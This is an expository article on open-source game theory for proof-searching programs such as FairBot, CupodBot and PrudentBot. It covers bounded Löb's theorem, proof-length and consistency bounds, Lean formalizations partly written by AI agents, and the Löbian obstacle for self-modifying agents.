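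Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a theorem about one specific system, Peano Arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. They prove that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists in a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n, whereas Critch and colleagues assumed a linear bound. Proving the degree-16 bound took about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in Duclaux and colleagues' Lean formalization. Their result that two FairBots cooperate had depended on assuming such a bound, and the theorem allowed them to prove it without further assumptions.

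A polynomial bound is enough because the argument requires checking only short proofs. With a suitable choice of m, their length is at most some power of log₂k, and any fixed power of log₂k eventually falls below k. An exponential bound would be too large for this argument. If checking a proof of n symbols took 2ⁿ symbols, a proof of log₂k symbols would use the entire budget of k, and a proof twice as long would need k².

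The degree does affect how large k must be before everything fits. Suppose the proof to be checked has exactly log₂k symbols. The table compares a cost equal to the proof's length with a cost equal to that length raised to the 16th power. Both costs are invented to show how differently they grow.

| Budget k | Linear cost, log₂k | Degree-16 cost, (log₂k)¹⁶ | Does the degree-16 cost fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
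| 10⁶ | 20 | 6 × 10²⁰ | no |
| 10¹² | 40 | 4 × 10²⁵ | no |
| 10³² | 106 | 3 × 10³² | no |
| 10³³ | 110 | 4 × 10³² | yes |
| 10⁴⁰ | 133 | 9 × 10³³ | yes |

Leaving aside budgets of one or two symbols, the degree-16 figure drops below k only once k reaches a little over 3 × 10³². The linear figure is always below k. Even if checking took 100 times the proof's length, it would fit in budgets of about 1,000 symbols or more.

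The budget that two FairBots need could be higher or lower than 3 × 10³². Degree 16 is an upper bound on the computation needed for checking, and Duclaux and colleagues did not measure the actual amount, which could be far lower. They also count every formula that appears at each step of a proof, and they do not use the abbreviations that Critch and colleagues allowed. But it is optimistic to assume that a proof has exactly log₂k symbols. If the proofs had 100 × log₂k symbols, degree-16 checking would not fit until k reached about 7 × 10⁶⁹.

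### A threshold nobody has computed

The actual threshold also depends on N, the length of the general proof in step 6, and nobody knows N. Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that their system proves □ₖP[k] → P[k] for FairBot. The theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't show how long the proof is. So they know that a threshold exists, but not its value.

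Only some of FairBot's properties depend on the threshold. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot and is safe from exploitation at every budget, because both follow from soundness alone. It is proven to cooperate with a copy of itself only above the threshold, and the same is true with CooperateBot, although the proof in that case is presumably short.

A designer who picks a budget of 10¹² symbols therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether two copies will cooperate. At very small budgets they will not. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so a budget too small for the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)" is also too small for its proof. For budgets between that size and the threshold, the theorem does not determine the outcome. If the designer sets the budget too low, both owners get 1, as they would have without the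 programs.

To compute the threshold, someone would have to track the proof lengths through every step. The level-by-level calculation for modal agents uses provability logic, and Critch and colleagues list as an open problem a bounded version that would track how long each proof needs to be. They also propose extending the program that evaluates matches between modal agents so that it reports the budget each search requires. For two FairBots, this would replace "large enough" with a number that an engineer could compare with a real machine's capacity.

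### When the theorem produces defection

Bounded Löb's theorem applies to any statement that a short enough proof would make true, including statements about defection. Critch and colleagues apply it to CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), also known as CupodBot, which reverses FairBot's rule.

```
CupodBot(k), given the opponent's code:
    search through all proofs of at most k symbols
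    if one of them proves that the opponent, given CupodBot(k)'s code, defects:
        defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

If its proof system is sound, CupodBot(k) never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that defect against it. Let P[k] be the statement "CupodBot(k), given its own code, defects". If P[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, CupodBot(k) finds it and defects, so □ₖP[k] → P[k] holds for every k. By the theorem, two CupodBots with a large enough budget still defect against each other and get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each.

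Critch and colleagues argue that two organizations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they reveal their internal rules to each other, each may then be able to predict that the other will defect, and that prediction can be self-fulfilling. They therefore advise an institution to adopt something like FairBot's rule, under which better understanding leads to cooperation, before it reveals its inner workings. This advice rests on an analogy, since institutions do not search for formal proofs.

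Even specialists can miss an outcome of this kind. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against CooperateBot, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent if its budget is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects shows that the first half of the conditional is false, which quickly gives a proof of the whole conditional, and DIMCID then defects. So DIMCID defects if there is a short enough proof that it does, and by bounded Löb's theorem such a proof exists whatever the opponent does. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* had already reported that Critch's IndignationBot, a program with a limited search, defects against CooperateBot and everyone else.

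### FairBot against CupodBot

Bounded Löb's theorem does not settle the match between FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k). If there were a short proof that CupodBot cooperates, FairBot would find it and cooperate. A sound system would then have no proof that FairBot defects, so CupodBot would find none and cooperate too. But to apply bounded Löb's theorem, this argument must be provable within the system, and such a proof cannot assume that the system is sound. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and left the proof as an open problem.

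CupodBot's rule is FairBot's with the actions swapped, so by symmetry the two programs ought to take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot cannot cooperate with a defector, so it would have to defect while CupodBot cooperates. The difficulty with this argument is that the programs are not perfect mirror images, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use.

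Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It has one symbol for cooperation and one for defection. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which, and the system also includes this axiom with the symbols exchanged. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore produces another valid proof, because the axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not mention actions, the rules of logic apply to both symbols equally, and the action axiom turns into its exchanged version. The new proof has the same length, because each symbol adds one to a proof's length.

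Another obstacle was that a sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, which stays the same when the action symbols around it are exchanged. The exchange would turn "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot" into "CupodBot defects against FairBot", but the proof requires "FairBot defects against CupodBot". So Duclaux and colleagues name each program by an expression that itself contains the action symbols. The expression consists of a template, which the program shares with its mirror image, and the order in which to fill in the two actions. Exchanging the symbols reverses the order, so the expression then names the mirror image.

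With this in place, the match takes only a few lines to settle.

1. FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it. CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects against it. Exchanging the actions turns one of these statements into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
2. If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But FairBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false, and a sound system proves nothing false.
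3. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects by default and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

The argument uses neither Löb's theorem nor any estimate of proof length, so the result holds at every budget of 10 symbols or more. When the budget is above the thresholds for the two matches between copies, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 submits FairBot(k) | Player 2 submits CupodBot(k) |
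|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits FairBot(k) | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 submits CupodBot(k) | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

A player choosing between these two programs does better with FairBot whatever the other player submits. In the original game, the same kind of comparison leads both players to defect, but here it leads both to submit FairBot, and the two programs cooperate.

The symmetry proof requires the two programs to have equal budgets, since otherwise they are not symmetric. A CupodBot with a much larger budget than FairBot's might be able to prove that FairBot's search fails. It would then defect, and its owner would get a payoff of 1.

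## Finding the proof or being given it

When two FairBots have a large enough budget, bounded Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of their cooperation exists within it, but someone still has to find that proof. Finding a proof can take so much more computation than checking one that the agents may do better if someone else finds it and gives it to them.

### Search against checking

The alphabetical search that Critch and colleagues assume is hopeless even for fairly short proofs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁶⁹⁹) possible texts of 1,000 symbols. A computer testing 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

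A computer has to read all 1,000 symbols of a 1,000-symbol proof to check it. In a well-designed format, each line names the rule that justifies it and the earlier lines that the rule uses. The checker doesn't have to search for them, so its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. The table assumes a checker that handles a million symbols a second.

| Length of proof | Texts of that length | Time to check one proof |
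|---|---|---|
| 1,000 symbols | 10¹⁶⁹⁹ | a thousandth of a second |
| 1 million symbols | a 1 followed by 1.7 million zeros | 1 second |
| 1 billion symbols | a 1 followed by 1.7 billion zeros | 17 minutes |

The degree-16 bound from Duclaux and colleagues concerns formal proofs that a check would succeed. A computer that runs the checker doesn't have to write such a proof, so the bound does not apply to these times.

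Practical theorem-proving software searches with heuristics, such as working backward from the goal or trying facts that helped with similar goals, rather than alphabetically. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to agents that search this way, and note that the proof of bounded Löb's theorem does not depend on the order in which an agent tries the texts. The argument does require a complete search, because it starts from the fact that FairBot(k) cooperates if a proof of at most k symbols exists. This is false of a program that gives up after an hour and misses a proof that its heuristics ranked low. The designer of such an agent would also have to show that its heuristics find the proof.

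Heuristics save time only when there is a proof to find. No proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate, so FairBot(k) must rule out every text of up to k symbols before it defects. Even if k were only 1,000, the search would never finish.

### Accepting a proof from a stranger

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from untrusted sources. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program on the computer sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer uses the program and the policy to work out what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. The program's author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the computer's owner does not have to trust the author. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy.

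Two agents could exchange proofs in the same way. A sound proof system has no proof of a false statement, so FairBot can accept a proof from its opponent, a third party or an unreliable AI system without exposing its owner to a payoff of 0. But FairBot must write the statement to be proved itself, using the opponent's code it has read. Otherwise an opponent could send a valid proof that some other program cooperates.

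The checker has to withstand deliberate attack, because an opponent that gets a false proof past it earns 3. *SafeVerify*, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, addresses this problem by comparing a submitted Lean file with a specification of what the file should prove. This is safer than only compiling the file, because a dishonest submission could add its own axioms, manipulate Lean's environment, or exploit bugs in the routines that help people build proofs. One project that uses the tool offers bounties for proofs through smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically.

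A proof about two programs can be reused in every later match between them, so someone has to find it only once. But a thousand programs form 500,500 pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. Finding a separate proof for each pairing would take a lot of work, which makes general results such as Critch's theorem about G-fair agents more valuable.

### How FairBot's rule changes

The smallest change to FairBot is to have it try the supplied text before it searches.

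```
FairBot(k), given the opponent's code and a supplied text:
    if the text is a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent,
       given FairBot(k)'s code and any text at all, cooperates:
        cooperate
    otherwise: search through all proofs of at most k symbols, as before
```

Löb's argument still applies to this program. If a proof of at most k symbols exists, the program cooperates whatever text it receives, because it finds a proof by searching if the text doesn't contain one. The text therefore affects only how long the program takes to decide.

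In this version, a large budget also requires little extra computation. A program given the right proof doesn't search, so its owner can set k far above the unknown threshold, and raising k barely lengthens the proof. Someone must still write out that proof, though, and nobody knows how long it is.

If the program receives no valid proof, it begins a search that it cannot finish, but its owner needs it to stop and defect. Changing the last line of the rule to "otherwise: defect" makes Löb's argument fail, because the program then defects whenever nobody supplies a proof, even if one exists. The claim that the program cooperates given any text is now false, since it defects when given a blank page, so two copies could never receive a valid proof of that claim about each other.

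The claim to be proved could instead be that the opponent cooperates if it also receives a valid proof. A dishonest player could then send the other side a proof but give their own agent a blank page. Their agent would defect while the other cooperated, so the dishonest player would get 3 and the other player 0. To prevent this, both agents could read the same publicly posted text, and each could require a proof that the opponent cooperates when it reads that text.

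For two copies, such a text would have to prove that the checker accepts it. This is impossible if the claim quotes the text in full, because a proof contains the statement it proves, so the text would have to be longer than itself. Giving the text a short name avoids this problem, but the text must still prove that it is valid. In a closely related open problem, Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a proof that begins "This proof is a proof of C" and goes on to derive C, where C is the statement to be proved.

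A different condition avoids the difficulty. Each program cooperates if the posted text is a proof, at most k symbols long, that the two programs would take the same action as each other on every posted text. If both programs use this rule with the same limit k and write the claim in the same way, they test any text against the same claim and so take the same action. Proving this only requires working through their code, without Löb's theorem. Posting the proof makes both programs cooperate, even if one of them contains an extra comment. If the proof system is sound and both programs see the same text, neither can cooperate while the other defects.

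But this condition admits fewer partners than FairBot's. Given a blank page, the program defects while CooperateBot cooperates, so no proof can show that they act alike. The program therefore defects against CooperateBot, and for similar reasons against an ordinary FairBot.

Critch and colleagues describe a human counterpart of the posted proof, which they call a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then attach the inspection records to a signed document stating that both will cooperate. Each already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each can conclude from the document that the other will. The document is not a contract and enforces nothing. Most of the work goes into the policies and the inspections, and the document only triggers the policies.

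### Proofs written by people and AI systems

Recent work shows that people and AI systems can find proofs about these programs. At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Duclaux and several colleagues presented *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which formalizes nine programs in Lean. The researchers wrote proofs of the outcomes of the 45 possible pairings by hand and had Lean check them. They then built a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem about its outcome, with a proof that Lean accepts. The system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

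That is a high rate, but people had already shown that all 45 outcomes could be proved, so it is weak evidence of how the system would do on a match whose outcome nobody knows. Translating ordinary language into Lean also brings back the problem of specification. If the system misunderstands a strategy, the theorem will be about the wrong program, and Lean will still accept the proof.

The longer paper by Duclaux and colleagues covers 78 pairings of twelve programs. It settles 69 and leaves nine undecided, each of which depends on an open question about the length of certain proofs. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. The work took about two months and produced around 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The table lists the stages of the work and the number of days in each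 on which the researchers or their agents recorded changes.

| Stage | Days with changes | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The proof system, and bounded Löb's theorem on an assumption about the cost of checking | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of that assumption | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for the twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

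The assumption about checking is now proved for this system, so nobody has to prove it again. After that, proving the outcome of each settled pairing took fewer than 300 more lines. Adding another simple program should therefore take far less work than one would expect from the total of 159,000 lines.

Readers do not have to read all those lines either. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean, including the proof system, the length of a proof and the way a program runs. A reader who accepts these definitions, an existing library of mathematical logic and Lean's kernel can rely on the kernel to check the rest, no matter who wrote the proofs. AI systems that often make mistakes are well suited to this kind of work, since a failed proof wastes computing time but cannot establish a false theorem.

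FairBot accepts only proofs in its own proof system, so it would not accept these Lean proofs. Duclaux and colleagues reason about that system from outside, in Lean's own logic, and can show that a suitable proof exists without writing it down. The two owners can use such a result to predict what will happen, but they cannot give it to FairBot as a proof.

In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, another 2026 project, agents act through a wrapper, software that holds each of them to the action it declares. A Lean proof shows that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, and is sometimes better. Nobody has to prove anything about the individual agents, or read their code when they meet. However, the theorem covers only games whose payoffs are ordered like the Stag Hunt's, in which a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate too. It does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma,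 where that player would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

### An answer that nobody had proved

Critch and colleagues wrongly expected DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot, and they gave that answer in a footnote without a proof. The mistake illustrates why machine checking is useful even for programs of a few lines.

DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, though it is easy to conclude otherwise. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Because CooperateBot never defects, this conditional looks false, so it seems that DIMCID would find no proof of it and would cooperate. But the conditional is false only if DIMCID cooperates, so this argument assumes its conclusion.

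Writing the rule in symbols exposes the circle. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q "the opponent defects". The conditional then amounts to "p or q", so the rule is

p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

Duclaux and colleagues could apply bounded Löb's theorem to every opponent at once because a proof of p is nearly a proof of "p or q" for any q.

The correction also settles FairBot against DIMCID, a match that Critch and colleagues had listed as a challenging open problem. DIMCID always defects when its budget is large, so a sound system has no proof that it cooperates. FairBot's search therefore fails and it defects too, leaving each program's owner with 1.

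The refutation is short enough to check by hand, so a careful reader could have found it without Lean. But the original error was in an answer that seemed too obvious to need a proof. For every pairing used in the experiments, however obvious its outcome seems, the software that assembles the Lean library requires either a theorem giving the outcome or an explicit statement of what the outcome depends on.

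### Running the search

In all of this work, people and AI systems prove what the programs would do, and the programs never run their own searches. Duclaux and colleagues note that a computer could complete FairBot's search in principle, but call this "computationally impractical".

Critch and colleagues proposed an experiment with two FairBots on an ordinary computer that would avoid the blind search. The experimenters would write FairBot in a language built for formal proofs, such as Coq or HOL, and give it a heuristic search. The researchers also asked how far the two programs' code could differ before cooperation broke down. They expected a trade-off, since agents that vary more would take longer to verify than agents that follow a common standard.

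In September 2026 Levine was still suggesting a basic version of the experiment as a first computation for mathematicians. It would use a weak proof system and two fully specified agents, and record the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Finding that budget would be harder than getting the agents to cooperate. A heuristic search can find one proof that works, or someone else can supply it, but showing that a smaller budget would fail requires ruling out every shorter proof. Exhaustive search can do this only when the proofs are very short. Longer ones would require a mathematical argument that no shorter proof exists.

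## What a self-referential proof system cannot certify

Some agents also have to prove, during a match, that another agent's search will find no proof. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and a FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If proofs have a limited length, PrudentBot may be unable to prove that the FairBot's search fails, even though a longer proof of this exists.

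Agents that have to trust a proof system as well as use it face a different limit. No consistent system can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that acts on proofs in the same system, and letting the agents search more extensively for proofs doesn't solve this.

### AntiBot

When a proof search fails, a proof system can always prove that it failed by checking that no text within the budget is a valid proof. But the number of texts grows exponentially with the budget, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out. This leaves open whether a shortcut could always prove the failure within the search's own budget.

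Duclaux and colleagues show that no such shortcut exists, using a program called AntiBot that does the opposite of what it proves about itself.

```
AntiBot(k), given the opponent's code:
    search through all proofs of at most k symbols
    if one of them proves that AntiBot(k) defects against this opponent:
        cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Let D be the statement "AntiBot(k) defects against a copy of itself".

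1. If D had a proof of at most k symbols, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, which would make D false. A sound system has no proof of a false statement, so D has no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. D is true.
3. If the system could always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search of budget k, it could prove D within k symbols. Step 1 rules this out.

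So at every budget, at least one search fails and the consequence of that failure has no proof within the same budget. The argument does not show how much longer the proof must be. It also concerns a program designed to produce this result, so it leaves open whether PrudentBot can prove that an ordinary FairBot's search fails.

### How long a proof of consistency must be

FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot because no proof of at most k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates. If one did, combining it with the short proof that DefectBot defects would give a proof of a contradiction at most slightly longer than k symbols. Conversely, a contradiction proves everything, so a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols could be extended into the proof FairBot(k) searches for. Proving that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot is therefore almost the same task as proving the bounded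 consistency statement "no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction".

By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. But for each particular n, it can prove that no proof of length up to n does, because only finitely many texts need checking. The logician Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long the shortest proof of this bounded statement is. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) reviews what he and others have since found.

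Friedman proved a lower bound of n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. The proof uses a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". "AntiBot defects" is a sentence of this kind, so AntiBot can illustrate the argument. The version below uses Duclaux and colleagues' degree-16 bound on checking proofs and ignores constants.

1. If D had a proof of k symbols, the system could confirm that proof in about k¹⁶ symbols. It would then have proved that AntiBot cooperates, which contradicts D. So there would be a contradiction of about k¹⁶ symbols.
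2. D therefore follows, in a few lines, from the statement that no contradiction is that short.
3. Every proof of D has more than k symbols. A proof of the consistency statement must therefore have about k symbols too, or a few more lines would turn it into a proof of D that is too short.

If n = k¹⁶, proving the consistency statement for n takes at least about n^(1/16) symbols. For n = 10¹² that is only 6 symbols, so the bound is very weak. Faster proof checking gives a higher bound.

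Pudlák showed in 1986 that a system such as PA can prove, for any particular n, that none of its own n-symbol proofs ends in a contradiction. He also gave an upper bound on the length of this proof, which is polynomial in n. The system cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, so the system can show that each line is true, and therefore that the last line is not a contradiction.

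Pudlák also found much tighter bounds for systems that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, if proofs may use the C-rule, which allows naming something once it has been proved to exist. The table gives the length of the shortest proof, ignoring constant factors.

| What the system must prove | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| PA, about PA up to n symbols | n^ε | a polynomial in n |
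| A finitely axiomatized system with the C-rule, about itself up to n symbols | n/(log n)² | n |
| PA+1, about PA up to n symbols | log n | log n |

The third row is low because PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the proof needs little more than the digits of n.

Pudlák's upper bound is compatible with Duclaux and colleagues' view that the matter is open. They ask whether PA can prove the statement for n in about n symbols, and a polynomial bound allows n² or n¹⁰. The lower bound allows proofs much shorter than n. Even the bounds in the second row would not settle the question. For n = 10¹², they put the shortest proof between about 6 × 10⁸ and 10¹² symbols, each multiplied by an unknown constant. If the constant in the upper bound were 3, the shortest proof could exceed a budget of 10¹² symbols.

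Logicians rarely need exact proof lengths. Freund and Pakhomov remark that the choice of proof format does not appear essential to their results, because standard formats can imitate one another with only polynomial growth in length. But for an agent with a fixed budget, switching to a format that doubles the length of proofs could turn cooperation into defection.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues had asked for a PrudentBot with a limited search, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. PrudentBot(k) cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Both searches use the same proof system. Duclaux and colleagues could determine what PrudentBot(k) does only by assuming either that the proofs it needs about failed searches fit within k symbols or that they do not. The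 table shows the payoffs under each assumption for large k, with the payoff to PrudentBot's owner listed first.

| Opponent | If the proofs fit | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot(k) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot(k) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| CIMCIC(k) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CupodBot(k) | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If the proofs do not fit within the limit k, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen programs in the study, including its own copy. Its owner would then do worse than FairBot's owner in exactly the matches where the two were supposed to do equally well. PrudentBot would still do better than DefectBot against CupodBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects. CupodBot can find a short proof that DefectBot defects. But PrudentBot defects because its proof search fails, and CupodBot might be unable to prove that the search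 fails, so it would cooperate and get 0.

The 2014 PrudentBot avoided the problem by using PA+1 for its second test. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true in their framework, where every program searches in the same system, but a designer could let a bounded PrudentBot search in both PA and PA+1. As the third row of the earlier table indicates, PA+1 can prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot using one general argument and the digits of k, which fits the budget easily for large k. Two such PrudentBots should then cooperate by bounded Löb's theorem, because PA can verify that the short PA+1 proof exists. Neither Pudlák nor Duclaux and colleagues state this as a theorem.

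The other remedy is to keep one system and give the second test a larger budget. Pudlák's upper bound implies that a budget polynomial in k is enough for the second test to succeed against FairBot(k). For cooperation, the opponent must also prove, within its own budget of k, that PrudentBot's second test succeeds. It cannot write out a proof much longer than k, but a short general argument that the long proof exists would be enough. Such an argument seems likely because Pudlák's construction follows the same recipe for every n. However, Duclaux and colleagues prove no outcome for a PrudentBot with two different budgets, so it is not yet known whether a larger second budget produces cooperation.

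### The undecided matches

The same difficulty accounts for all nine matches that Duclaux and colleagues left undecided among their twelve main programs. In each match, one program cooperates only if it finds a proof, and the other cooperates only because some search fails.

| Needs a proof | Opponents in undecided matches |
|---|---|
| FairBot(k) | DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot(k), DIMDID(k) |
| CIMCIC(k) | DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot(k), DupocTrollBot(k), CupodBot(k) |

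CupodTrollBot is the simplest example. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same length limit, fails. If such a proof exists, both owners get 2. Otherwise FairBot defects, so its owner gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's owner gets 0.

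DBot causes the same difficulty without searching for proofs. It runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then does the opposite of its opponent's move. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that its own proof search against DefectBot fails.

Finding a proof in one of these matches would answer a question about consistency. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the undecided proof fits within k symbols, the system can prove in only slightly more than k symbols that it has no contradiction of nearly k symbols. The extra length grows like (log k)², because the number k has to be written out. If such consistency proofs always need 2k symbols, all the undecided proofs will be too long to fit within k.

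CIMCIC's match with CupodBot has three possible outcomes, because both programs search for proofs. CIMCIC looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates if CIMCIC does. If it finds one, both cooperate. If it does not, it defects. CupodBot defects too if it can prove that CIMCIC defects, and both owners get 1. Otherwise CupodBot cooperates, and CIMCIC's owner gets 3 while CupodBot's gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that none of these proofs fit, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption. In one experiment, they simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation when the proofs did not fit, compared with 959 when they did. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

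Programmers can often avoid the problem by not making cooperation depend on a failed proof search. CupodTrollBot could compare its opponent's text with CupodBot's, as CliqueBot does. FairBot could then prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates by working through the comparison, which takes far fewer steps than ruling out every possible proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper on FairBot, published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They asked whether an agent that takes an action only after proving it acceptable could approve a successor built on the same principle. They called such designs "tiling" because each agent would repeat the pattern of the one before.

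Suppose the agent manages an account and makes a payment only if it can prove that the payment is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. Let P be "this payment is safe".

1. The successor makes the payment only if it finds a proof of P. So if it makes the payment, □P is true.
2. To conclude that the payment is safe, the agent needs □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, the agent's system proves □P → P only if it proves P.
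4. The agent can therefore approve the successor's payment only if it can already prove that this payment is safe.

An agent usually builds a successor to consider options it has not examined itself, and it would have little use for one if it had already checked every possible payment. It therefore wants to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent's proof system cannot prove this.

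Despite this obstacle, an agent can still verify some properties of its successor. If the successor's code blocks every payment above $100, the agent can prove this from the code without trusting the successor's future proofs. The difficulty arises only when the successor's good behavior depends on its proofs being true.

An agent can approve a successor whose proof search has a fixed budget if the agent's own budget is far larger. For any particular n and P, PA can prove "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P". If such a proof exists, PA proves P, and if none exists, PA can confirm that by a finite check. This helps little in practice, since a successor will usually have more computing power than its predecessor. The agent also cannot cover all budgets with one theorem of this kind, because bounded Löb's theorem would then give it proofs of P itself, whether or not P was true.

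### Updating a verified agent

Updating a verified agent need not cause trouble. If the next opponent can read the new code before acting, it can look for a new proof about that code without having to trust the previous version. This requires another verification but does not involve the Löbian obstacle.

If an agent may change after the opponent reads its code but before the agent acts, the opponent must reason about code that nobody has written yet. Suppose the agent accepts an update only with a proof in PA that the updated version will cooperate. To conclude that any updated version will cooperate, the opponent must infer "the new version cooperates" from "PA proves that the new version cooperates", and PA cannot justify this step when nothing else is known about the new version.

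An opponent that uses PA+1 can justify trusting the agent's new version, as long as that version always finishes and gives an answer. If the new version defected, PA could prove this by tracing the program's run. PA would then have proved both that the new version cooperates and that it defects, which an axiom of PA+1 rules out. So one extra axiom is enough for an opponent to trust an agent's updates, although the agent cannot justify the same trust within its own system. If the agent accepted updates based on proofs in PA+1, the opponent would need PA+2.

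PA+1 proves that no opponent that always halts can exploit FairBot(k). By the same argument, PA cannot prove this for every k at once, because such a proof would show that no FairBot(k) ever cooperates with DefectBot, and therefore that PA is consistent.

### Agents with different proof systems

Two FairBots can cooperate while using different proof systems that share a common core, but agents with different systems cannot always accept each other's proofs. An agent that uses PA+1 can accept any proof written in PA, because PA+1 includes all of PA's axioms, but an agent that uses PA cannot accept PA+1 proofs that rely on an axiom that PA lacks.

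A shared core also does not make both systems safe. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent if PA is, but the added axiom is false. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will defect, because PA proves none. But this FairBot proves from its false axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0. The example requires proofs of unlimited length. If the opponent searched only for contradictions of at most k symbols, FairBot's system could prove by a finite check that the search fails. A proof that the opponent cooperates would then make the system inconsistent, so FairBot would be safe.

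Differences in strength between proof systems matter most to an agent like PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent's searches fail. Suppose PrudentBot uses PA for its second test and meets a FairBot(k) that searches in PA+1. PrudentBot then has to prove in PA that PA+1 has no contradiction of about k symbols. Pudlák conjectures that when one system proves another consistent, as PA+1 does for PA, the weaker system's shortest proofs of such statements grow faster than any polynomial in k. If so, no polynomial increase in PrudentBot's budget would let it find these proofs for all k.

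A proof of Pudlák's conjecture is probably a long way off, because Freund and Pakhomov note that it would also prove P ≠ NP, the famous unproven claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a skeptic who accepts only a weak system and wonders whether PA contains a contradiction. If the conjecture is true, any proof she would accept could rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it might not persuade her to stop looking.

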